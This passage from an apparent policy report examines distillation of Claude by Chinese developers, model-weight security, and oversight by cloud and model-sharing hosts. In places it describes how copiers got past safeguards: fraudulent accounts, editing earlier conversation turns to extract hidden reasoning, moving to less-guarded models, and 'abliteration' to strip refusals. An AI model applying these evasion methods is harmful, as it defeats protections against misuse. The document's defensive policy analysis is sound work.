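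By Anthropic's account, a campaign usually starts with a proxy service, which resells Claude access to people Anthropic doesn't serve. The service opens thousands of accounts with false names, stolen payment cards or stolen keys. The developer sends programming tasks and other problems through these accounts and saves the replies. It especially tries to get the reasoning trace, the working a model writes before its final answer, which Anthropic normally hides or summarises. The developer then discards bad examples, sometimes using Claude to grade them, and trains its own model on the rest.

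Some developers can collect Claude's answers without writing the questions themselves. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly sent some of their own customers' requests to Claude, gave the customers Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors. The people who asked those questions may not have known that anyone was recording them, and Anthropic cannot recover a transcript that a reseller has already sold.

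| Developer | Exchanges Anthropic counted | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

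The total is about 190 million exchanges, which news reports have rounded up to nearly 200 million. The companies' totals cover such different periods that they are misleading as a ranking. DeepSeek's daily average was more than three times Moonshot's, though its total was about half as large. Not every exchange became a training example. Z.ai, for instance, used most of its traffic to clean up material it had already collected.

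Simple limits on each account's use would catch some of these accounts and miss others. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Over ten days, Moonshot spread almost 300,000 requests across 5,380 accounts, which is fewer than six per account per day, and plenty of ordinary customers send more than that. To find a campaign spread this thinly, a lab has to notice what the accounts have in common, such as payment details or network addresses, and a small lab may not have the staff to do this.

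Anthropic says it is highly confident about who ran these campaigns, but it has published only part of the evidence and competes with the companies it accuses. American agencies accused six Chinese companies of model distillation in an advisory on 8 September, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). China's commerce ministry says the American government's charges have no basis in fact or law, as Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports.

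The best-known charge, that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, is weaker than the general one. When the White House made it in July, researchers pointed to the lack of evidence, and some credited Moonshot's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Anthropic's September report doesn't supply that evidence. In it, Anthropic accuses Moonshot of collecting answers mostly from Opus, a different Claude model, and the only attempt on Fable that it describes is Z.ai's. Some of Moonshot's 23 million exchanges also came too late to have influenced Kimi K3, which was released in July.

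### What distillation transfers

The campaigns mainly targeted programming, reasoning, data analysis and the use of software tools. Anthropic reports, based on its own experiments, that distillation can substantially improve a model in these areas with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It also found that training on a stronger model's reasoning can help a weaker model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, even when the exchanges contain little about either. That is plausible for hacking, which depends heavily on general programming skill.

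Yet blocking dangerous requests does seem to hinder some copying. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai set out to copy American models' hacking skills by having them solve security puzzles. It tried Fable first, but Fable's safeguards against hacking spoiled the results. Anthropic says Z.ai's employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American lab's top model because they judged those models' safeguards weaker. This is some support for The Decoder's guess that Anthropic's filters had kept advanced hacking out of any answers Moonshot copied. A filter can protect the specialised part of a skill while the general part leaks through harmless programming questions, and it can also lead copiers to switch to a less guarded service.

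Safeguards mostly don't transfer to a model trained on another model's answers. A copier collects useful answers and has little reason to collect refusals, and *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) cites studies in which distilled models often lost the safety training of the models they learned from. The copier can train its own model to refuse dangerous requests, so this loss is partly a choice. If the copier publishes the weights, refusals would offer little protection, and the risk depends on how much ability the copy gained.

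Nobody has measured how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation. EconoTimes notes that neither the American advisory nor Anthropic's figures show this, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats the size of the benefit as the central question. Counting exchanges can't settle it, because a million answers to easy questions might improve a model less than a thousand answers to hard ones. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to help develop its training infrastructure and study model designs. Such help speeds up a rival's research without distillation, and a lab would struggle to tell it from ordinary programming.

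### The October countermeasures

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. Specifically, the company said distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

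The defences focus on reasoning because it is more useful for training than the final answer alone. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports a test in which Anthropic trained copies on the outputs of Claude Opus 4.8. A copy trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. How much protection the summaries gave depends on the copy's score before training. If that was 60%, summaries still produced more than half of the improvement that full reasoning did. *The Distillation Game* (2026) also warns against assuming that summaries remove the risk, since models in its experiments learned a fair amount from them.

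Anthropic has added three kinds of obstacle to copying Claude's hidden reasoning. First, it restricts what people can do with that reasoning. On Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, API accounts opened after 31 August 2026 can't alter earlier parts of a conversation, which copiers used to do to make Claude reveal its working. Second, a two-stage filter looks for attempts to extract the reasoning and blocks them. Third, Anthropic sets tighter limits on accounts that keep trying and, since 24 September, has charged them for blocked requests. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack.

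The company says the filter wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests. Even so small a rate can produce many mistakes, because nearly all requests are innocent. If a share *π* of requests come from distillers, and the filter catches a share *d* of those and wrongly blocks a share *f* of the rest, then the share of blocked requests that really come from distillers is

*πd* ÷ (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

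Suppose a filter catches 90% of distillers' requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of other requests. If one request in a hundred comes from a distiller, about 90% of the blocks are correct. If only one in a thousand does, more than half of the blocks affect innocent customers. Bans should be more accurate than blocks on single requests, because a lab can base a ban on a pattern of many requests.

Some developers have also reportedly had to update their software, and Anthropic says it gave up "meaningful" revenue by turning away traffic amounting to trillions of tokens. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens, each trillion is worth $10 million. That is a significant sum, but small compared with what Anthropic has committed to spend with Amazon.

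Anthropic measured the claimed reduction itself and can count only the extraction it detects, so if copiers learned to evade detection, that would also look like a reduction. A 90% cut may not be enough, either. If exchanges fell in proportion, 190 million would become 19 million, more than the 16 million that Anthropic called industrial-scale in February. A 99% cut would leave about 2 million. Copiers also adapt quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

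Outside research also casts doubt on defences against distillation. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) argues that a defence can work against one kind of attacker and fail against another, so a test that doesn't specify the attacker may overstate the protection. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that some defences look effective at first but fail once the copier trains its model further.

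The next open-weight models will be a better test. If copying helped their developers a lot in keeping up, and the October defences work, the lag should lengthen in 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro came too early to show this, because Moonshot published it only three weeks after Anthropic's announcement and must have collected most of its training data before the announcement.

### Guarding the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model itself, so they don't need to distil it. In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, described 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing employees to exploiting unknown software flaws. They proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

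| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough budget of one operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateur | $1,000 |
| 2 | Skilled individual | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gang or insider | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | $10 million |
| 5 | Leading state agency on a top-priority operation | $1 billion |

Some levels are much harder to reach than others. A company can reach the lower ones through ordinary good practice, such as using strong passwords, patching software promptly and giving few people access. RAND's researchers thought that the fifth level was out of reach at the time and would require years of work and help from governments.

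Labs' public statements place them around the middle of RAND's scale. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a security standard meant to stop most thieves, including organised criminals, but not sophisticated state attackers. Shortly before the release, it had excluded theft by some insiders with privileged access from the standard, which therefore falls short of RAND's third level, read strictly. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended RAND's second level for models with certain dangerous abilities and higher levels for models that could automate AI research. OpenAI's framework requires stronger security for models it rates "High" but doesn't use RAND's scale. These statements mostly describe what a lab intends to withstand, and outsiders can't easily check them.

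Because model weights are large, a lab can slow their theft by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them, as Anthropic does. A model of 1.1 terabytes takes about three hours to copy at 100 megabytes per second but nearly 13 days at one megabyte per second, which gives security staff time to notice. The limit hardly affects honest customers because text is compact, with a billion tokens taking up only about four gigabytes. It doesn't help against someone who carries a drive out of the building, so the lab also has to control who can enter and require a second person to approve access.

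Better security is expensive and slows down researchers who work with the weights every day. It is most valuable while no open-weight model matches the lab's. A state that had stolen Mythos 5 in June would have had it for about five months before anyone could download a comparable model. After that, the theft would have given the state much less of an advantage, but by then the lab has a newer model to protect. Theft would mostly harm people outside the company, so a lab that considers only its own interests will probably spend too little on security.

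### Methods, and the people who know them

A rival can also rebuild a capability from a description of how the first lab did it. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017, and every competitor could use it. By contrast, OpenAI left the model's size, training data and methods out of its March 2023 report on GPT-4, citing both competition and safety.

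The nine-month halving time that Pilz and colleagues reported for image recognition gives a rough idea of how much secrecy can delay others. At that rate, a lab that publishes a method that halves the cost of training gives everyone else about nine months of ordinary progress at once. Keeping the method private delays them by at most those nine months, and by less if someone else finds it sooner.

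When a lab keeps its methods secret, another developer often reproduces the capability and publishes how. OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and hid both the model's reasoning and its training recipe. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which performed similarly on many tests, and published a detailed account of how it trained the model. Some people accused DeepSeek of copying OpenAI's outputs, which DeepSeek disputed. Either way, OpenAI's secrecy delayed the spread of the capability by only a few months, and DeepSeek's paper then made a working method public.

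When labs keep nearly everything secret, outside researchers can't check their safety claims, and smaller labs can't adopt their protective methods. It makes sense for labs to publish research on safeguards and evaluation freely, and to withhold mainly the training methods that make a dangerous ability much cheaper to develop. Deciding which methods to withhold is hard because a method that improves reasoning improves nearly everything. Labs also have a commercial reason to call a profitable method dangerous.

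Employees who leave a lab take knowledge with them, however little the lab publishes. Courts can punish them for copying files. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for copying more than a thousand confidential files about the company's AI chips and computing systems. But a court usually would not punish an engineer who remembers which experiments failed and so saves a new employer from repeating them.

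A lab can divide projects so that few people know a whole method, though this also keeps colleagues from spotting one another's mistakes. Non-compete agreements can delay staff from joining rivals, but California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, doesn't enforce them for ordinary employees. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some staff in Britain from joining rivals for up to a year. That is longer than the measured lag in hacking, so much of what the person knew might be out of date by the end. But the restriction would also apply to someone leaving to work on safety elsewhere, and paid leave is a poor substitute for a year's work.

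### Safety or revenue?

Distillation is an ordinary technique that Anthropic itself calls legitimate. Interconnects points out that prominent early research on reasoning built on Google's Gemini models. A university group that trains a small model on a few thousand answers uses the same method Alibaba allegedly used. Anthropic therefore objects only to covert, industrial-scale campaigns conducted without permission. Fraud and the use of stolen payment cards are wrong whatever the data is for, but permission is a weaker basis for a safety rule because a lab can refuse permission merely to avoid competition.

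Critics also see a double standard. AI companies trained their models on books and websites without the authors' consent, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books. The headline of *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) includes the joke "How the turn tables". The criticism is a fair reply to a lab that complains of theft, but it doesn't answer the safety argument, because a copied hacking skill is just as dangerous even if the company it came from behaved badly.

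The commercial motive is easiest to see when a safeguard has little to do with a dangerous ability. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it would make the model less effective at some work on building competing models, which it expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic (Willison, 2026). Users could tell when Fable 5 blocked hacking or biology requests, but these limits were invisible, so a researcher whom Anthropic had misjudged would get worse answers without knowing there was anything to appeal. There is a safety case for slowing reckless rivals, but the restriction also protects Anthropic from competition with careful developers.

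Most of the other measures serve both public safety and the lab's commercial interests. Guarding weights protects a company's most valuable property, and blocking distillation protects its lead in programming, which brings in much of the revenue. Restricting Mythos is different, because Anthropic gave up sales to nearly everyone who might have paid for it. The overlap is useful when it leads a lab to pay for protection that the public also needs. It becomes a problem when a lab asks governments or cloud companies to help enforce its terms. They would have good reason to help stop fraud and the copying of dangerous skills, but much less reason to enforce a ban on competing products.

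## What can cloud providers and model-sharing sites see and stop?

A cloud provider knows far less about its customers' work than a closed lab knows about what people ask its model. It can see who pays, how many chips they use and for how long, but it normally can't see what the chips are calculating. A model-sharing site can inspect every file it distributes, but it can't track a file after someone downloads it.

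### What a cloud company learns about a customer

Suppose a start-up rents machines to train a model that finds software flaws, then sells access to the model from the same machines.

| Step | What the cloud company knows | What it normally can't see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening an account | Name, payment method, internet address | Whether the name is real, and who controls the firm |
| Reserving a cluster | Type and number of chips, network, dates | What the customer wants them for |
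| Training | Power use, traffic between machines, how busy the chips are | Code, training data, any model the customer started from |
| Serving the model | Amount and timing of traffic in and out | Which model is running, what users ask and what it answers |

Account details are the easiest information to fake. American providers don't ask customers a standard set of questions, though they normally require an email address and a payment method, according to *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposal from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control agency. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) mentions websites that already claimed to sell AI-generated photographs of fake identity documents.

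Chip counts are much more reliable, because the provider bills for them. They also set a ceiling on what the customer can have computed. If *n* chips each perform *r* useful operations per second and the customer has them for *t* seconds, the total is at most

*C* = *n* × *r* × *t*.

An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training. A start-up with 1,000 of them for 90 days can perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which it could use to train one large model or fifty small ones.

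The provider can also recognise when a large model is being trained, because the chips stay busy at a steady rate and exchange data in regular ways, with little traffic to the outside internet. Serving a model instead produces a stream of requests and replies. The provider can probably tell the two apart, but these patterns don't reveal whether the training text was poetry or working attacks. If the start-up's users then break into other companies from their own machines, the provider may see nothing unusual. It is more likely to find out about an attack that comes from its own servers, because the victim can trace the traffic and complain.

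Cloud companies deliberately limit what they can see of their customers' data, since a bank or hospital might not rent machines from a company that read its files. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, describes how these companies use encryption and written assurances to protect customers' confidentiality. It warns that governments could require them to access and hand over much more than usage records.

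### Securing, recording, verifying and enforcing

Heim and colleagues argue that cloud companies could act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, much as banks help governments detect money laundering. They describe four roles for cloud companies and would apply the scheme only to customers whose work needs computing power on the scale used for the most advanced models.

In its most familiar role, as a securer, a cloud provider guards the building, updates the hardware's built-in software and keeps customers' systems separate. A closed lab that rents machines from the provider relies on these measures to protect its weights. Heim and colleagues think a security-conscious provider and a careful customer can together keep out most opportunistic thieves, but almost certainly not a state's hackers.

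Keeping records is the easiest role, since providers already keep most of the relevant records for billing. Records seldom prevent an attack, but they can help police identify the attacker. Resellers would have to keep them too. The Bureau of Industry and Security complained that hackers who use rented American machines can quickly move to new ones, and that foreign resellers might not record who their customers are.

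Verifying what customers say is harder. Heim and colleagues cite programs that learned from over 3,000 jobs on a university cluster and could tell ten model designs apart with 95% accuracy. But researchers had mostly run these jobs themselves, with more uniform software than real customers use, and nobody was trying to hide anything. A 5% error rate would also mean misjudging about 100 out of 2,000 large jobs, which may be too many when an error means reporting an innocent company to the government. A customer could disguise its training run, but this would usually make the run less efficient, and the waste might deter customers when a job costs tens of millions of dollars.

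To learn what data or model a customer is using, a provider currently has to look at the customer's files. Some newer chips may offer a way around this with a sealed area called a trusted execution environment, where a customer can run a program and produce proof of what it ran without showing the program to the provider. A customer could prove, for instance, that it had carried out a required safety test. Heim and colleagues say that nobody has fully validated these methods in commercial use. The sealed area also hides the work of customers who don't want to prove anything, so it would help only if a rule required customers to supply the proof.

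Any provider can cut off an account immediately. Cutting off a particular model is harder, because the provider can't see which customers are running it. If a government declared a published model too dangerous to run, cloud companies could act against customers they already knew were using it, but they couldn't search their rented servers to find the others.

All four roles assume that the provider is independent of the customer, but Google trains its models in its own data centres, and Amazon is both a supplier to Anthropic and a shareholder in it. Heim and colleagues point out that companies with such close ties have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports. They suggest whistleblower protection, direct inspections and perhaps licences for providers. Those measures need skilled government inspectors, so cloud companies can do the least of the government's work in overseeing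 the largest developers, whose training runs matter most.

### Know-your-customer proposals since 2021

In January 2021, on his last full day in office, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies. The concern then was foreign hackers who rented American machines to steal data and spy. The department asked for comments that September and received 21. Many commenters supported keeping records, but some doubted that identity checks would stop skilled attackers. Others said a threat to cut off foreign customers would drive business to foreign clouds.

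President Biden added AI to the plan in October 2023, and the Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft rule on 29 January 2024. It would have required American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities, make foreign resellers do the same, and report any foreign customer training a large model that might help with cyberattacks. The rule would also have let the Commerce Department restrict the accounts of known abusers, or of customers from countries with many abusers. A provider with good enough measures against abuse could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks.

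The draft applied only to foreigners, so a foreign attacker could escape the check by claiming to be American, unless the provider checked Americans too. Heim and colleagues preferred to include American customers but to check only those who used computing power at the frontier. There would be few enough of them for a provider to investigate each one thoroughly, including who ultimately owned it, as banks do with high-risk clients.

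These two designs suit different threats. A thorough check on a few dozen large customers could expose a secret training run, but it would miss a criminal who rents one server to attack a water company. A light check on every foreign customer might help police trace that criminal, but it would mean collecting personal details from many people who have done nothing wrong.

Neither design became law. Comments on the draft closed in April 2024, and Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed the draft as a proposal in a version based on a March 2025 copy.

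*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export under US rules, and repeated this in 2014. A Chinese company that needed a licence to buy an advanced chip could therefore rent the same chip in a third country without one.

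### The rule of November 2026

The government narrowed that gap on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states the aim as preventing companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting machines in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's official term for AI.)

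Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that it knows will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Officials decide each application individually. Chip sellers and data centres must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

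The duty continues after the sale, so if a data centre in another country already has the chips and later starts serving a Chinese company above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". Under American export law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability and deliberately avoiding the facts, so an operator can't protect itself by not asking. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia has told its customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients.

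This is a kind of know-your-customer rule, but much narrower than the 2024 draft. It covers overseas data centres and depends on where the customer's parent company has its headquarters, regardless of what the customer is training. An Indian or French company could rent 10,000 chips in the same building to build a hacking model, and the new check on remote access would not apply.

Systems that recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt. A Chinese retailer could therefore rent several thousand chips for recommendations without a licence, provided it didn't also use them to train a language model. The data centre's operator normally can't see what is running on the chips, so it couldn't be sure the retailer was meeting that condition. It would probably rely on a written promise from the customer, and perhaps check whether the traffic and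 power use fit a recommendation system.

### What 750 chips can do

The threshold for "significant" computing power is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 15,800, so about 760 H100s reach the threshold. Newer chips score higher, so fewer are needed.

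European law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (FLOP). At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second each, 750 chips perform 3 × 10¹⁷ per second together, so they would need

10²⁵ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 13 months. Other jobs take far less. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text, and running a finished model takes about two. The table applies this to a model with 1.1 trillion weights, the size of Amazon's Ergo, and assumes that every weight takes part in processing every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights at a time, which would make the last two jobs shorter still.

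| Job | Operations | Time on 750 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A training run at the 2023 American reporting threshold | 10²⁶ | 10½ years |
| A training run at the European threshold | 10²⁵ | 13 months |
| Training DeepSeek-V3, the base of R1, from the chip-hours DeepSeek reported | 4 × 10²⁴ | 5 months |
| Training a model of 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens | 2 × 10²² | 21 hours |
| Fine-tuning a model of 1.1 trillion weights on 300 million tokens | 2 × 10²¹ | 2 hours |
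| Running that model for 100 million tokens, as in one of AISI's simulated attacks | 2 × 10²⁰ | 12 minutes |

Fine-tuning and text generation use chips less efficiently than a large training run, so the times at the bottom of the table are too short. Even if the true times are ten times longer, a customer could fine-tune the model in a day and carry out a simulated attack in two hours without reaching the threshold.

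The rule therefore mainly hinders companies that want to train new frontier models or serve millions of users. A developer that wants to perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days needs about 32,000 chips at the rate used here, though Heim and colleagues put the figure at around 60,000. It could hardly rent that many in separate lots of 700. The threshold is also much lower than the one in Biden's 2023 order, which told companies to report only clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second, equivalent to around 100,000 H100s at full speed.

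The rule does almost nothing about people who modify or run models published by others. A model with 1.1 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs about 16 H100s to hold it in memory. A customer just under the threshold could therefore run over 40 copies at once, which is more than a gang that hacks into companies would need.

A limit on the number of chips has different loopholes from a limit on total operations. Under a limit on the total, a developer could train for three months at one cloud company, then move the half-finished model to another and continue, and no single provider would see the whole run. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the rate of use as well. The November rule does limit the rate, so moving the run doesn't help, but a developer can stay under the limit and train for longer. The time this takes also falls every year. If the computing needed for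 a given ability halves every nine months, as it did for image recognition, a job that takes 750 chips 13 months today would take them about 24 days in three years' time.

A developer could also rent from several data centres at once. The rule counts data centres together if they are "linked", meaning they share work and data as a single system. A customer renting 700 chips from each of five unrelated companies might stay below the threshold at all of them. Training one large model across all five would be slow, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but running 200 separate copies of a finished model would be easy.

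It isn't clear how the rule treats several small customers at one site. The official summary refers to computing power for "companies" from the listed countries, while the background section refers to "an entity". If officials count each customer separately, ten unrelated Chinese firms could rent 700 chips each in one building without a licence. If officials add the customers together, the data centre would need a licence once it took on a second firm. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the counting method among the main issues for companies to raise before comments close in January 2027.

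### Gating, labelling and removing models

A developer that never rents a large cluster may still depend on a model-sharing site to distribute its work. Hugging Face, the best-known of these sites, hosts more than two million models. A publisher there can gate a model by requiring people to log in, share their contact details and accept its conditions before they can download it. The publisher can approve requests automatically or one at a time. Gating creates a list of people who have the file and deters some casual users, but an approved user can pass the file on, as happened with Meta's LLaMA.

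The site also asks uploaders to name the model they started from and displays the result as a family tree. This works because most uploaders have no reason to lie. Many of those who strip out refusals even advertise it by putting "uncensored" or "abliterated" in the model's name. (Abliteration finds the pattern of internal activity behind refusals and removes it.) A site could find hundreds of these models with a simple search, but if it deleted them, uploaders would choose other names. Labels are more useful for protecting careful users, such as a hospital that wants to avoid adopting a model without safeguards.

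Hugging Face already scans uploads for code that could attack the downloader's computer. No existing scan can determine from the weights alone whether a model would help attack someone else, so the site would have to run the model and test it. If a person spent half an hour on each model, testing two million models would take a million hours, or about a year's work for 500 people.

A site could do much less work by using the family tree. A modified model usually keeps most of its parent's abilities, so the site needs to test only the most capable parents thoroughly. AISI's full set of narrow hacking tasks, for example, uses at most 875 million tokens per model. Running it on 16 H100s would take about three and a half days for a model with 1.1 trillion weights, and perhaps several times as long in practice. A site, or a government institute on its behalf, could do this for a few dozen models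 a year. Each descendant would then need only a short test of whether it still refused dangerous requests.

It is less clear what the site should do with the results. If a model is dangerous, the site could restrict access to every modified copy that no longer refuses dangerous requests. But if the original model is freely available, a skilled user can download it and remove the refusals themselves. Restricting the modified copies therefore mainly hinders people who lack that skill. That group is large and includes some criminals, so the restriction seems worthwhile where testing shows a serious danger. But being able to restrict modified copies would be a poor reason to allow the original to be published.

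Removing a model after publication has mixed results. In June 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a version of GPT-J that a YouTube creator had trained on posts from an extremist message board. People had already downloaded it more than a thousand times and could still share their copies. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for image models, banned models that imitate real people after pressure from payment companies. Two months later, 404 Media reported that users had copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. The ban removed the models from the site where most people would have looked for them, but users could still upload them to a site with looser rules.

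### Clouds that run open models for their customers

A cloud company can see far more when it runs the model itself. On Bedrock, for example, Amazon installs the model, so it knows which one is running and can filter its inputs and outputs. It can also decline to offer a model. A large host will usually install the developer's original version, with its refusals intact, and has little reason to offer an anonymous copy with the refusals removed.

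These services still have limits. Amazon also lets customers upload and run their own modified weights on Bedrock. It could test whether these models still refuse harmful requests, but the weights belong to the customer, which may regard them as a trade secret. Amazon has promised customers that Bedrock doesn't store their requests or the model's answers by default, though it runs automatic checks for abuse. Checking each request separately can catch an obvious demand for an attack, but it may miss someone who divides the attack into harmless-looking steps, because noticing this requires a record of the earlier steps.

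A host that checks identities carefully also has to pay for the checks, and it loses business to hosts that don't. If one host refuses to run Kimi K3.1 Pro for a customer, dozens of others can offer the same model the same day. A closed lab doesn't have this problem, because a customer refused by Anthropic can get Claude only through fraud or a reseller. The disadvantage to careful hosts is a good argument for imposing the same minimum duty on all hosts, and many of them might prefer that to being careful alone.

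### Should hosts be liable?

Present law relies mostly on complaints. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a hosting company isn't liable for illegal material a user has stored unless it knows about the material and fails to act quickly. Governments can't require it to monitor everything. American copyright law has a similar notice-and-removal system.

A system of notices works only if some models are illegal. In most countries, people can lawfully publish a capable model with its refusals removed, so a host that receives a complaint about one can enforce only its own terms. Legislators can define some categories fairly easily. A British government bill introduced in 2025 made it a crime to distribute models designed to produce images of child sexual abuse. A definition that covers models unusually good at hacking but excludes good programming assistants is much harder to write.

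Making hosts pay for any harm caused by the models they host would solve the problem of definition by leaving the judgement to them, but they would probably remove almost everything. Suppose a sharing site's lawyers think that a typical hobbyist's model has a one-in-100,000 chance of contributing to an attack that costs $100 million. The expected cost to the site is $1,000, and most such models earn it nothing. These figures are invented, but any small risk of a very large payment gives a site that hosts millions of free files the same reason to remove them. Large developers could still afford to distribute their own models, but universities and volunteers would lose their main way to share theirs.

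California came close to imposing a more specific duty in 2024, when its legislature passed Senate Bill 1047. The bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer that bought enough computing power to train a frontier model, ask whether it meant to train one, and be able to shut down its work. Operators that failed to comply would have faced civil penalties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, mainly over the duties it placed on developers.

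Penalising a host for skipping a specific precaution seems better than holding it responsible for everything its customers do, because a company can budget for steps such as identity checks and prove that it took them. Cloud companies might be required to check who controls their largest customers and to investigate credible complaints within a day or two. Model-sharing sites could be required to keep accurate records of which models were built from which, and to act on test results from a government institute. Companies could do all of this without reading private data or guessing which of two million files is dangerous.

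### Would a ban on hosting a dangerous model work?

Some people would go further and forbid cloud providers and model-sharing sites from offering certain models at all. The argument has a sound basis, because courts can fine companies that have offices, staff and bank accounts, and few companies can serve a very large model to many customers. An American order against one model could remove it from Hugging Face and the main American clouds within days. Most law-abiding businesses would then stop using it, as would many people who don't know how to run a model themselves.

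The order wouldn't affect copies that people had already downloaded, and even a few thousand of those are enough to keep a model in circulation. File-sharing networks can distribute it without a central company that a court could fine.

Private hardware limits what cloud providers can see and stop more than the size of the largest models suggests. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. People can compress a model by storing each weight in half a byte, with some loss of quality. A model with 1.1 trillion weights then takes up about 550 gigabytes, which fits across two desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Apple sold such computers for about $10,000 each in 2025.

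But desktop computers are slow. At 15 tokens per second, a plausible speed for such a pair, writing 100 million tokens would take 77 days. A rented group of 16 H100s could process that many in about ten hours at the training rate, and perhaps a few days in practice. The desktops would also read text faster than they write it, which narrows the difference. A ban on hosting would therefore considerably hinder a gang that wants to hack one company after another. It would hinder someone seeking advice on a biological weapon much less, because 200 long answers come to perhaps 200,000 tokens, which the desktops could write in about four hours.

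Cloud companies would also struggle to enforce a ban on the servers they rent out. They could easily remove the model from their own catalogues, but a customer can upload the weights to a rented server under any file name. To find them, the provider would have to inspect customers' memory or make every customer prove which model it was running. A list of forbidden files wouldn't be enough, because changing a few weights produces a file that no longer matches. A list of permitted models would be harder to evade, but every company would have to register its private models before running them, which is a very large intrusion to find a few offenders.

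Foreign services would still offer the model. Alibaba runs its own sharing site, ModelScope, and a large cloud business, and an American ban on a Chinese model would give Alibaba no reason to remove it from either. Heim and colleagues expect that strict rules in one country would push malicious customers towards countries with less scrutiny, and that honest customers might follow if they feared for their confidentiality. If the American government demanded details of European customers, it would also risk breaking European privacy law. European courts have already struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States.

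## What can governments require before a model is released?

Cloud companies and model-sharing sites mostly deal with models that already exist, and by then some copies may be out of their reach. A government can act earlier by requiring the developer to test a model, report the results or wait before giving anyone outside the company access to it.

A lab can take these steps voluntarily, but it may lose customers if it spends an extra month on tests while its rivals sell. If the law requires the same month of testing from every competitor, the lab still releases later but doesn't lose market share as a result. Governments also have knowledge that developers lack. An intelligence agency may know which unpatched flaws a hostile state is exploiting, or what a terrorist group has tried to make. The agency can use that knowledge to test a model without revealing what it knows to the company.

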